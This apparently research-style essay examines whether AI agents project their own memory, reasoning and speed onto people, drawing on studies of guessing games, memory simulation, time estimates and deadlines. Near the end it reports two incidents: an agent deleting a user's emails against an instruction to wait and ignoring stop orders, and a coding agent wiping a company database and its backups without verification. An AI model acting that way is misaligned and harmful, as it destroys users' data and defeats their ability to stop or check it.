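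The way a choice is framed also sways current models, so they are not perfectly rational choosers who expect everyone else to be the same. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium version of 100 products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure, such as a small treat, as when the prompt presented it as practical. People shift in the same direction, but only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as theory and evidence on people would predict. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect of framing.

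Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became more advanced, their answers became more human-like on tasks about preferences but were often rational on tasks about beliefs. The models were answering for themselves rather than predicting people's answers, but the finding could still help in looking for projection. If models assume people are like them, newer models should be better than older ones at predicting what people like and worse at predicting how people handle evidence.

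### Guessing games against human opponents

In one classic game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22. If everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, they all pick 0.

Real people stop reasoning well before they reach 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, nobody chose 0 and only 6% chose a number below 10. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), the choices that players suggested to their teammates averaged 36.56. The best number against such a group is about 24, so a player who follows the logic all the way down to 0 will probably lose.

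In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play 16 versions of the game that other researchers had already run with people. The prompt described the opponents, and each model answered 50 times. The models generally chose more sophisticated numbers than the original participants had, which Alekseenko and colleagues take as a sign that the models assumed their opponents were more sophisticated. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models often lost by playing "too smart".

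The models did adjust to the description of their opponents, choosing numbers close to 0 against people at a game theory conference and much higher ones against first-year students. Projection predicts an adjustment in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Still, it is hard to infer a model's expectations from a single number. A model that picks 12 and is playing to win must expect an average of about 18, but if it is partly reproducing the textbook solution, the 12 isn't evidence of what it expects of people.

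Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the published solutions to famous games, whereas people have to work them out with limited reasoning ability. Teo proposes, among other tests, rewording the games to see whether the models still behave the same way. It would also help to ask the model to predict the average pick before it chooses a number, since a low pick with an accurate prediction would point to retrieval.

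The two-player game counts against the idea that the models were projecting flawless logic. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If one picks 0 and the other 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, which is closer to 0. Picking 0 therefore never loses, and a player can see this without predicting what the opponent will do. None of the five models worked this out. In an earlier study, only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0. Alekseenko and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that models were less sophisticated than people in a game about requesting money.

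People expect language models to reason well. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants picked lower numbers when playing against language models than against other people.

### Exam questions as a test

More agents explain things to their users than play guessing games with them. Yongsatianchot suggests looking for the curse of knowledge in education, where experts routinely overestimate what beginners know. Exam questions would suit this well, because schools can count how many students got each one right. A model that finds every question easy can't use its own difficulties to judge which ones students will find hard, and if it assumed students were as capable as it is, it would expect too many of them to pass.

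A model can rank questions correctly by difficulty and still overestimate how many students will solve them. It might predict that 85% will solve a question that only 60% can. To test for projection, a researcher could pick pairs of questions that students find equally hard, where the model solves one and fails the other. If the model predicts lower marks on the questions it fails, it is probably basing its predictions on its own ability. The lower predictions could also come from wording that confuses the model and that it predicts will confuse students, so the questions in each pair would need to be similar in style.

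### Whether models act on what they know

Passing a test based on false-belief stories doesn't show that a model will use the same knowledge when it is doing a task. These stories are common in training data, so a model could learn how they end without learning to keep track of anyone's beliefs. An agent is also rarely asked a question as direct as "Where will Alice look?" It has to notice without being asked that, for example, a manager hasn't heard about the shipping costs.

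Li and colleagues measured both in their negotiations, though these were between models, not with people. Each negotiation included one issue on which the two sides wanted the same thing. When asked afterwards, the negotiators identified that issue as shared 36.9% of the time. Only 23.4% of their deals gave both sides what they wanted on it, about the same as the rate for random deals that both would have accepted (24.8%). Because a deal needs both sides to agree, one side may have seen the common interest and failed to communicate it. But the agents made little use of what they had understood.

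Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, built a game in which a player has to act on other people's beliefs without describing them. The player reads about people moving objects between containers and going in and out of a room. Someone, perhaps the player's teammate, must then name what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns the team one point, and the player can give up half a point to tell the teammate what is there. Telling leaves the team half a point better off if the teammate has the wrong idea and half a point worse off if the teammate already knows, so the player has to work out what the teammate believes before deciding whether to speak.

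Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks, although GPT-4 had already solved 75% of the false-belief stories in an earlier study. The most recent models matched people at tracking what others know, and the best of those that could reason first were nearly perfect. The human group was only ten people, recruited through online channels about AI alignment, so it shows little more than that people can play the game. These results suggest that older models could answer questions about what others believe but could not act on it, and that this gap has largely closed in short games like this one.

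When models that couldn't reason first still made mistakes, they tended to tell the teammate the answer whether or not the teammate needed it. A player with the curse of knowledge would instead keep quiet, assuming the teammate already knew. These models were also bad at noticing when they lacked information and should ask for it. A model with a poor idea of what it knows can hardly use that idea to judge what others know, though its knowledge could still affect its answers in other ways.

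In Ackerman's game, adding irrelevant events to the story had little consistent effect on models that answered at once. Their scores fell when the story included more changes in what people believed, for instance when a teammate's belief became false and then true again. Models that reasoned first showed a similar pattern. An agent that manages a month of correspondence among eight people has many more such changes to follow than a player in the game.

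## Whether models expect people to remember as they do

At nine in the evening, the manager and the agent agree to use "group A" to mean the suppliers that can deliver within a week, and to exclude any firm with a minimum order above $20,000. At seven the next morning, the manager opens a message that begins, "Group A is down to two after the exclusion we agreed." The agent still has the exact exchange in its context window, but the manager has slept since then and may have to scroll back to find out what group A was.

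If the agent wrote this because it expected the manager to remember as well as it does, it was projecting its own memory onto the manager. Researchers have good evidence that language models are bad at imitating human forgetting. They have much less evidence on the separate question of whether models expect their users to remember.

### Ten memory tests for people and models

For *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang and colleagues gave the same ten tests to 50 people and nine models. Some were traditional tests of short-term memory, such as repeating digits forwards or backwards. In others, participants kept track of who lived in which city as people moved, or studied a map for a minute and then answered questions about routes. In one, they had three minutes to read a passage of about 600 words and then answered ten questions without looking back at it. Someone reading 240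 words a minute would finish the passage with half a minute left.

Each model took every test 50 times with each of three prompts. The simplest prompt only described the task. Another told the model to simulate a human participant in a psychology experiment and described the conditions, such as the three-minute limit. The last added that humans have limited memory and so sometimes make mistakes.

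Wang and colleagues scored each model by how closely the spread of its results matched the spread of people's. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to become the other. If *F*(*t*) is the share of scores at or below *t*, then:

- *W* = ∫ |*F*ₚₑₒₚₗₑ(*t*) − *F*ₘₒdₑₗ(*t*)| d*t*
- similarity = 1 − *W* ÷ the range of possible scores

With two groups of equal size, *W* is the average gap after lining up both sets of scores from lowest to highest. Suppose three people recall 5, 7 and 8 digits, and a model recalls 20 on each of three runs, in a test scored from 0 to 20:

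- *W* = (15 + 13 + 12) ÷ 3 ≈ 13.3
- similarity = 1 − 13.3 ÷ 20 ≈ 0.33

With the plain prompt, every model's results on the real digit test had a similarity of 0.324 to human results, because no model forgot a digit. Comparing whole distributions also detects a model that recalls exactly seven digits every time, which would match the human average but not the differences between people.

The table shows average scores for GPT-5.4 on seven of the tests. The last column is for a memory module that the next part explains.

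| Test (highest score) | People | GPT-5.4, task only | GPT-5.4, told that humans forget | GPT-5.4 with the memory module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in order (20) | 6.88 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 19.00 |
| Digits in reverse (20) | 5.90 | 20.00 | 19.88 | 12.00 |
| Words recognised before a third mistake (100) | 34.49 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 19.20 |
| Questions about routes on a map (15) | 10.98 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 14.92 |
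| Questions about crafting recipes (15) | 12.57 | 15.00 | 13.00 | 14.96 |
| Questions about a factual passage (10) | 7.08 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.54 |
| Questions about a story (10) | 7.96 | 9.80 | 9.90 | 8.58 |

Telling GPT-5.4 that humans forget brought it close to people on the recipes but made little difference elsewhere in the table. Over all ten tests, its similarity to people rose only from 0.626 to 0.638, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 0.603. The reminder sometimes made models less like people. When GPT-5.4 had to track where people lived, its score rose from 8.84 to 10, further from the human average of 6.79. Qwen3-30B-Thinking forgot more than people do and recalled only 4.34 digits. Retelling a story was the only test on which the reminder helped most models.

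Examples worked better. GPT-5.4 came closer to human results on a test after seeing how five people had done on it, but seeing how people had done on a different test of short-term memory barely helped. The model seems to have learned what human results look like on one task without learning anything more general about how people forget.

### A memory with four slots

Wang and colleagues had more success when they restricted what the model could consult. Their module works in four steps:

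1. The model reads everything a person would see.
2. It writes notes into a store with four slots. Each note has a short label, such as "characters", and a summary. Once the store is full, the software rejects any new label until the model deletes an old one.
3. The software takes the original material away.
4. The model receives the question and its notes, and has to answer from those alone.

The limit of four comes from the estimate in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*. The module worked well for some small models. With it, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B recalled 7 digits, almost exactly the human average, and its similarity over the ten tests rose from 0.602 to 0.865. The leading models gained less, with GPT-5.4 reaching 0.743 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.672.

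Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated all twenty digits and answered all ten questions about the factual passage. The software limits the number of notes but not their length. For sequence tasks, the instructions asked for one to three items in each slot, which would allow twelve digits at most. To keep twenty, Claude must have put at least five in one slot. The module therefore depends partly on whether the model keeps its notes short, so it has the same problem as the prompts. It can also remove too much information. With the module, Llama 3 8B couldn't repeat any digits, and GPT-5.4 recognised fewer words than people did.

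Even when the totals matched, models and people made different mistakes. People who got one digit wrong also got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time. Models with the module did so 94.1% of the time, and often cut the sequence short. Models told that humans forget did so 56.1% of the time, and tended to give the full sequence with a digit or two changed in the middle. An agent relying on such a simulation might correctly expect the manager to forget a third of last night's decisions but misjudge which ones, and so give the wrong reminders.

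### Predicting which texts students will remember

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a more forgetful model would help a teacher. They had GPT-5.1 write ten fictional biographies, each with ten multiple-choice questions, and then produce four versions of each biography: one at a middle-school reading level, one in harder language, one that stated the key facts twice and one with irrelevant details added. A hundred people each read one version for three minutes and answered the questions from memory. The models then took the same test in place of a student.

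Without the module, the leading models predicted that students would answer every question correctly. This makes them useless for choosing a text, because a simulated student who always gets full marks scores the same on all forty documents. Wang and colleagues broke ties at random, so such a simulator would pick the document people remembered better in about half of all pairs.

The best result came from Llama 3 8B, a small model. With the module, it agreed with people on about 65% of pairs, compared with about 47% with only the task description. Other models didn't improve consistently.

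There are two reasons to treat the 65% with caution. With a hundred readers spread over forty documents, each document had an average of 2.5 readers, so one careless reader could change which document counted as easier. The pairs also came from the whole set of forty, and only 3 of the 39 possible partners for any document are versions of the same biography. About one pair in thirteen therefore involved the choice a teacher would usually face, between two ways of presenting the same lesson.

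Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what models expect people to remember. But "predicted" here means that the models got full marks while standing in for a student, not that they were asked how many questions a student would get right.

### Simulated pupils and real ones

A much larger study found the same pattern in children's reading. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 to questions about short texts they had read. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be right. The models answered between 95.6% and 98.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.7% for the 1,198 pupils used in the comparison. The newer, more capable models tended to score highest and so resembled the children least.

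Balog and Bakken then limited what the simulated pupil could remember, much as Wang and colleagues had done. In one version, the model read the text, wrote down four facts and answered every question from those facts. In the other, it saw the question first and picked out two relevant facts, like a pupil scanning the text for an answer. The table compares both versions with the 1,198 pupils. The last column shows how closely each group matched the pupils in which questions it found hard, where 1 is a perfect match.

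| Group | Gap from the pupils' average score, in percentage points | Correlation on which questions were hard |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the real pupils | 2.6 | 0.90 |
| Six models told to act like a fifth-grader | 26.9 to 29.8 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
| The same models with four facts from one reading | 3.1 to 12.9 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| The same models with two facts chosen for each question | 22.6 to 28.1 | 0.29 to 0.46 |
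| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.41 |

Limiting the models to four facts brought their average scores much closer to the pupils', but did little to show which questions the pupils found hard. Random guessing predicted this better than any of the six models with four facts, probably because guessing works well on true-or-false questions and badly on questions that require ticking every correct box, which the pupils also found hardest.

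Balog and Bakken also tested why the four-fact version worked. They had two of the models list twelve facts and kept four at random, and the results were about as good as when the models chose the four most important. The improvement came from having less information, whichever facts were missing. The models' notes were accurate, whereas a real ten-year-old might remember a funny detail and miss the point of the story, or remember a fact wrongly. Children's scores also depend on vocabulary, tiredness and interest, so memory doesn't fully explain the gap between pupils and models.

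### Imitating forgetting and expecting it

A model could know exactly how much people forget and still be unable to act it out, so a poor imitation of a forgetful student does not show that the model thinks people have perfect memories. To play a forgetful student, it has to give wrong answers on purpose while the right ones are in front of it, about as often as a real student would.

In one check, Balog and Bakken told two models to play a below-average reader who gets about 65–70% of questions right, very close to the pupils' actual score. Llama 3.3 70B still scored 27.7 points above the pupils, compared with 27.9 without the instruction. The prompt specified how well the student should do, so the model's near-perfect score can't be a measure of what it expected from the student. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the instruction and came within 7.3 points of the pupils.

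A small study of app design suggests that models can predict some human difficulties they don't have themselves. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) had ten people and two models, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carry out tasks in a language-learning app or a travel-booking app while explaining their choices. Some people made mistakes because they misremembered earlier screens. One, looking for the weekly goal setting, thought she had seen it under "learning plan", when it was in her profile. The models never made this kind of mistake, probably because the software gave them a full history of the screens they had visited and their reasons for each step.

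Without being asked, the models identified only 3 possible points of confusion for users across their 16 runs, while the ten people found 10. Zhong and colleagues then asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was as they went along. The odds that a person had found a screen confusing were 5.5 to 7.5 times as high when GPT-4 marked it as confusing as when it did not. GPT-4's ratings therefore gave useful information about where people get stuck that it had not reported unprompted. The ratings measured confusion rather than forgetting, so they don't show whether the same is true of memory.

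Agents could overestimate people's memories for reasons other than projection. Wang and colleagues warn that an assistant trained on simulated students who retain too much will probably overestimate how much real students remember. The assistant would have learned this error from its training, not inferred it from its own memory.

### Messages from deployed agents

Direct evidence from agents in everyday use is scarce, and most of it comes from Anthropic's advice to developers. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after long stretches of work the model can write messages that are hard to follow, with chains of arrows, too much technical detail and references to reasoning the user never saw. It suggests telling the model that its final message may be the user's first look at hours of work, and that "the vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs," so it should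 avoid labels it made up along the way.

This is close to the manager's "group A", except that the manager had seen that label and forgotten it, while Anthropic is mostly describing things the user never saw. An agent that refers to those things overestimates what the user knows, which is the curse of knowledge. Only a reference to something the user once read or said can show that an agent overestimates the user's memory. Anthropic's suggested instruction covers both cases by having the model explain each thing it needs from the user as if it were new.

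The model may be continuing in the style of the text already in its context window, as language models tend to do, without estimating anything about the reader. After hours of work, that text is full of the agent's own shorthand. Anthropic reports that the instruction reduces the problem, so the model can write for someone who needs reminding when a developer tells it to. But Anthropic gives no figures for how often the problem occurs, with or without the instruction.

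The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, uses little unexplained jargon, but its final message sometimes covers only the last step of the task, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. That is enough for a user who followed the earlier steps and remembers them. But in some applications users can't follow those steps, because by default the software doesn't pass on the short progress notes the model writes as it works. Anthropic recommends asking the model for a closing recap that makes sense on its own. The model-by-model summary in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still lists progress updates and final reports among the differences between Claude Fable 5.2 and earlier models.

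Developers can also help people remember without changing the model. In April 2026 Anthropic added automatic recaps to Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026*, a user who returns to a session sees one line about what happened while they were away, which is useful for people running several sessions at once. For the manager, that line could say that two suppliers can deliver within a week and have a low enough minimum order. The feature shows that Anthropic expects users to lose track, but not whether the model expects it too.

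### Two experiments that would help

Researchers could test the agent's expectations directly by giving it the same conversation with different timestamps. The manager would have agreed to the label "group A" five minutes ago in one version and ten hours ago in the other, and researchers would count how often the agent explains the label again in each. An agent that allows for forgetting should explain it more often in the ten-hour version. Wang and colleagues' tests can't replace this one, because their participants answered within minutes of seeing the material, and people presumably forget more overnight.

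To find out whether an agent bases its expectations on its own memory, researchers would have to change that memory. The four-slot module makes this possible. On the factual passage, people answered 7.08 questions out of 10. Llama 3.3 70B answered all 10 with the text in its context window, but only 4.92 with the module. Suppose researchers asked it to predict the human average, and it said 9 when it had its full memory. The projection formula then gives:

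- 9 = (1 − α) × 7.08 + α × 10
- 2.92α = 1.92
- α ≈ 0.66

With the module, the same α predicts a much lower estimate:

- (1 − 0.66) × 7.08 + 0.66 × 4.92 ≈ 5.7

A model that projects would switch from overestimating people to underestimating them, as Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's workers did when they were tired, while a model that had learned a wrong figure for human memory would keep giving 9 as its estimate. The researchers would need to ask about a new passage that the model could read in full, because otherwise it might infer from the gaps in its notes that the text was hard for everyone.

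## How agents misjudge the time people need

The agent might tell the manager that the supplier report will take two days, so the manager plans to read it on Thursday and goes to bed. At 2 a.m. the agent finishes and asks the manager to approve the report within ten minutes. It has overestimated how long it needs and underestimated how long the manager needs. It may also not know that the manager last wrote five hours ago.

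An agent can make any one of these mistakes without the others. Researchers have tested how well models estimate their own working time and the time that has passed, and some have studied models' estimates of how long people take to complete whole tasks. But the ten-minute deadline depends on how long a person needs to read a message and decide, and nobody seems to have tested how well models estimate that.

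### How long the agent's own work will take

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 tasks would take them, such as summarising a document or writing a short program, and then timed them. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's were 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically gave estimates that were too short and did not correlate significantly with the actual times. In a further test with agents, GPT-5 predicted that it would take about 25 minutes to build a set of software tests, but it took 57 seconds.

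GPT-5 seems to have done the reverse of projection and judged its own speed by that of people. Its training data contains many examples of how long tasks take people, but it can't observe how fast it runs, which depends on the hardware and on how busy the servers are. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its typical overestimate of its own time fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times. Garikaparthi attributes this to the extra reasoning slowing the model down, which brought its actual times closer to human ones, rather than to any improvement in its ability to judge its own speed.

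GPT-5 also seems to judge how long a task takes by how hard it sounds. In 11 pairs of tasks where the harder-sounding one was quicker, it correctly identified the slower task only twice, while guessing would have got about half right. However, the sample is small, and in four of the pairs the two times differed by less than a second.

Newer agents make more accurate forecasts. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three of them to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, including coding, web research and editing slides, and then ran the tasks with no time limit. The typical miss in the table counts errors in both directions, so forecasts of 5 and 20 minutes would both miss a 10-minute run by a factor of 2.

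| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too long | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |

Part of the improvement may come from the tasks being longer. Garikaparthi's tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds, so a guess in human minutes was bound to be far too long, while a 15-minute guess is close when the work takes 13. An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows how a model can look accurate by luck. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of a set of programming tasks. Claude took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were about four times too long.

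Over 4,100 sessions, the same researchers also asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Claude Fable 5 estimated that the professional would need about four times as long as it would itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%, so the larger difference isn't just a quirk of wording. When the question names a human, these models don't simply assume that the human works as fast as they do.

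An agent that underestimates how much slower people are can still estimate their time correctly if it also overestimates its own. The manager needs 40 minutes to check a report that the agent can check in two, which is 20 times as long. If the agent thinks it needs 10 minutes and allows a person four times as long, it arrives at the correct 40 minutes.

This also changes what projection would predict. An agent can only start from the speed it believes it has, so an agent that believes it needs 10 minutes would be less demanding than one that knows it needs two. With the earlier weight of α = 0.79, the deadline becomes:

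- (1 − 0.79) × 40 + 0.79 × 10 ≈ 16 minutes

That is still less than half of what the manager needs. Because of the agent's overestimate, the manager may also plan around a meaningless date or have to approve another "week" of work that would take the agent a few minutes.

### How much time has passed

A language model can't tell whether two messages arrived a minute or a month apart unless the text includes the time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects an agent's decision to look something up again. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to restaurant waiting times, which change by the minute. In each conversation, the agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on it. The agent can look again or answer from what it already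 has.

Each conversation came in three versions with different gaps before the last question. For fast-changing settings the gaps averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours, and for slow-changing ones 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again in each version. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed and scored 18 models against them:

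- score = ½ × (share of "look again" cases where the model looked again + share of "just answer" cases where it just answered)

A model that always looks again scores 50%, the same as guessing, because it gets 100% on half of the test and 0% on the other half. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

The models seem not to have considered the time at all. Timestamps appeared in fewer than 4% of the written reasoning of the Qwen3 models. Subtracting one time from another wasn't the main difficulty, since most models did no better when the software stated the gap outright, as in "2 minutes passed", and the rest gained at most 4%. Models looked things up more often in longer conversations, even when about the same amount of time had passed, which suggests that they used the number of messages as a rough measure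 of time. That measure would greatly underestimate the gap when a manager sends one message and then sleeps for ten hours.

Training helped much more than instructions. A general reminder to be aware of the time had little or no effect, while a detailed set of examples helped a few reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models on 50 of the settings with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the response people preferred and less likely to give the one they rejected. They gave more weight to cases on which the judges nearly all agreed. All five models improved greatly on the 26 settings left out of the training, so they had learned more than the right answers for particular topics.

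Agents also have trouble with deadlines. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested pairs of agents running a GPT-5.1 chat model, which had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer. The software timed each message at 150 words a minute, about the pace of human speech, and the agents knew this rule. They reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 when every message came with the remaining time.

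The agents weren't simply bad at negotiating. Given a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, they reached a deal in at least 98% of cases. Nor was four minutes obviously too short:

- 93 words per message ÷ 150 words a minute ≈ 37 seconds
- 240 seconds ÷ 37 ≈ 6 messages

Agents limited to five messages nearly always reached a deal, so six messages should have been enough. The agents had enough information to work out how quickly time was passing, but mostly failed to act on it. The pattern held when Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay, so the difficulty isn't specific to human speech.

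Current agents are good at one related task, saying afterwards how long a job took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked their three agents to do this for 23 finished tasks. With the full record of the session, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by only 7%. Without timestamps and other clues, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and the other two agents by about 2.6. The agents had been reading the time from their own logs, which is a good method, but those logs don't cover how the manager spent the evening. An agent may know that its last search ran at 1:58 a.m. and still not connect this with a message that the manager sent at nine.

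### How long a person needs

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of human working time with records of 1,000 tasks from JIRA, a system in which software teams log their work. The records held both the developers' estimates and the time each task took. The model saw only each task's title and description. In the table, the rank correlation shows how well the estimates order the tasks by length. The correlation of logarithms also takes into account how many times longer one task is than another.

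| Who estimated | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tasks with their actual times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as developers who knew the code and had done similar work. But a high correlation doesn't rule out projection, because a model that estimated every task at a tenth of its real time would still score 1 on both measures.

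Claude's estimates were too long for short tasks, too short for long ones, and more often too long overall. If Claude had projected a machine's speed onto the developers, its estimates should have been too short for all kinds of task. Forecasters with little information tend to guess near the middle, which would produce the errors observed, and Claude had only a title and a few lines of text. Lack of information therefore explains the direction of the errors better than projection does.

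The ten examples barely helped, which is a little surprising, since a few real durations might be expected to correct a wrong sense of scale. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how to predict human working time, also gave models reference points when it asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long experts would take. Providing reference points makes sense for getting the best estimate, but it can't show what a model assumes about people without them.

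All of these figures describe how long people take to do a job themselves. The manager instead has to read and approve the agent's work, and models have far fewer records of that to learn from. Anthropic's study, which estimates that Claude cuts the time for a typical task by about 80%, also leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work outside the conversation. Garikaparthi argues that agents have no basis at all for estimating how long a user will take to respond. This is too strong for reading time, because reading speeds are well known and a model can divide the length of the text by them. The claim is more plausible for the hours before a person opens the message.

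### When silence counts as approval

A ten-minute deadline is most dangerous when the agent treats silence as approval. People do this too, and it can be reasonable. A colleague who writes "I'll send this at five unless anyone objects" has usually picked a time when the others are at their desks.

How much an agent can learn from silence depends on the chance that the manager has seen the message. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the manager would object to the order after reading the report. A manager who is happy with it says nothing. One who objects stays silent only if they haven't seen the message or don't answer in time. At 2 a.m. there might be a 95% chance that the manager hasn't seen it. Assume, generously for a 42-minute read, that four in five managers who saw it and objected would answer within ten minutes:

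- Chance of silence from a manager who objects: 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.96
- Chance of an objection, given silence: (0.2 × 0.96) ÷ (0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 19%

The agent has learned almost nothing by waiting. Now suppose that it sends the report at ten in the morning and allows an hour, with only a 5% chance that the manager misses the message:

- Chance of silence from a manager who objects: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24
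- Chance of an objection, given silence: (0.2 × 0.24) ÷ (0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 6%

An agent would be projecting if it used the morning calculation at night because it assumed the manager was always available, as the agent itself is. But an agent that had no clock, or had one and ignored it like the models in Cheng and colleagues' tests, would make the same mistake without assuming anything about the manager's habits. No one seems to have published measurements of how often agents treat silence as approval, so it is hard to say how common the mistake is from either cause.

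### Actions that finish before anyone can stop them

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to," but it started deleting emails anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on to shut it down. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

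Yue says that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the resulting summary left out her instruction to wait. The history of the case supports her explanation. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the agent had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before she tried it on her real one, which was much larger.

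Projection explains this case less well, because an agent that overestimated how fast Yue could review its suggestions would still have shown them to her, perhaps with too little time to read them. This one didn't ask her at all. Its instructions may have contributed, since Yue had deleted all the instructions to be proactive that she could find but thought she might have missed one. The agent later apologized and admitted breaking her instruction, but that doesn't help much to identify the cause.

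Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because those orders were among the newest messages. The software may not have passed them to the model until the model had finished its current task. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop", so her wording may have mattered.

The agent worked faster than a person can, which made the harm to Yue worse. A human assistant who misremembered the instruction might have deleted only a dozen emails before she objected. But there is no sign that the agent judged her abilities by its own.

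An even faster case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its main database and backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the company's cloud provider. Someone reading at 240 words a minute gets through 36 words in that time. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. But the agent's speed mattered less here than it did for Yue, because nobody could step in partway through a single command. A slower model sending the same command would have done the same damage. The model later wrote that it had guessed and skipped verification, according to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. If so, the agent never considered whether a person could check its work in time.

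### Timestamps and enforced waiting

Timestamps are an obvious remedy because they are easy to add and give the agent a fact it otherwise lacks, but the tests suggest that they aren't enough. They raised the best score on TicToc by roughly ten points. In the negotiations, a running countdown raised the rate of deals from 4% to 32%, but about two-thirds still ended without a deal.

The form of the reminder also matters. In follow-up tests, Sehgal and colleagues found that verbal cues about urgency could work better than a numerical countdown. Repeating the total time limit didn't reliably help, and telling models to track the time themselves helped some and hurt others. Developers would therefore have to test each model with the reminder they plan to use.

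Software can also calculate the reading and typing times that models leave out. To give their test conversations realistic timestamps, Cheng and colleagues assumed that users read about 238 words a minute and type about 37. At that typing speed, a 50-word reply adds about 1.4 minutes to the manager's 42 minutes of reading. The earliest reasonable deadline is therefore about 43 minutes after the manager opens the report, plus time to check and decide.

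A program could reject any deadline shorter than this, whatever the agent believes about the manager. Garikaparthi similarly advises developers to schedule work using records of how long past tasks took rather than a model's own estimates. Developers could do the same for people by logging how quickly the manager usually answers.

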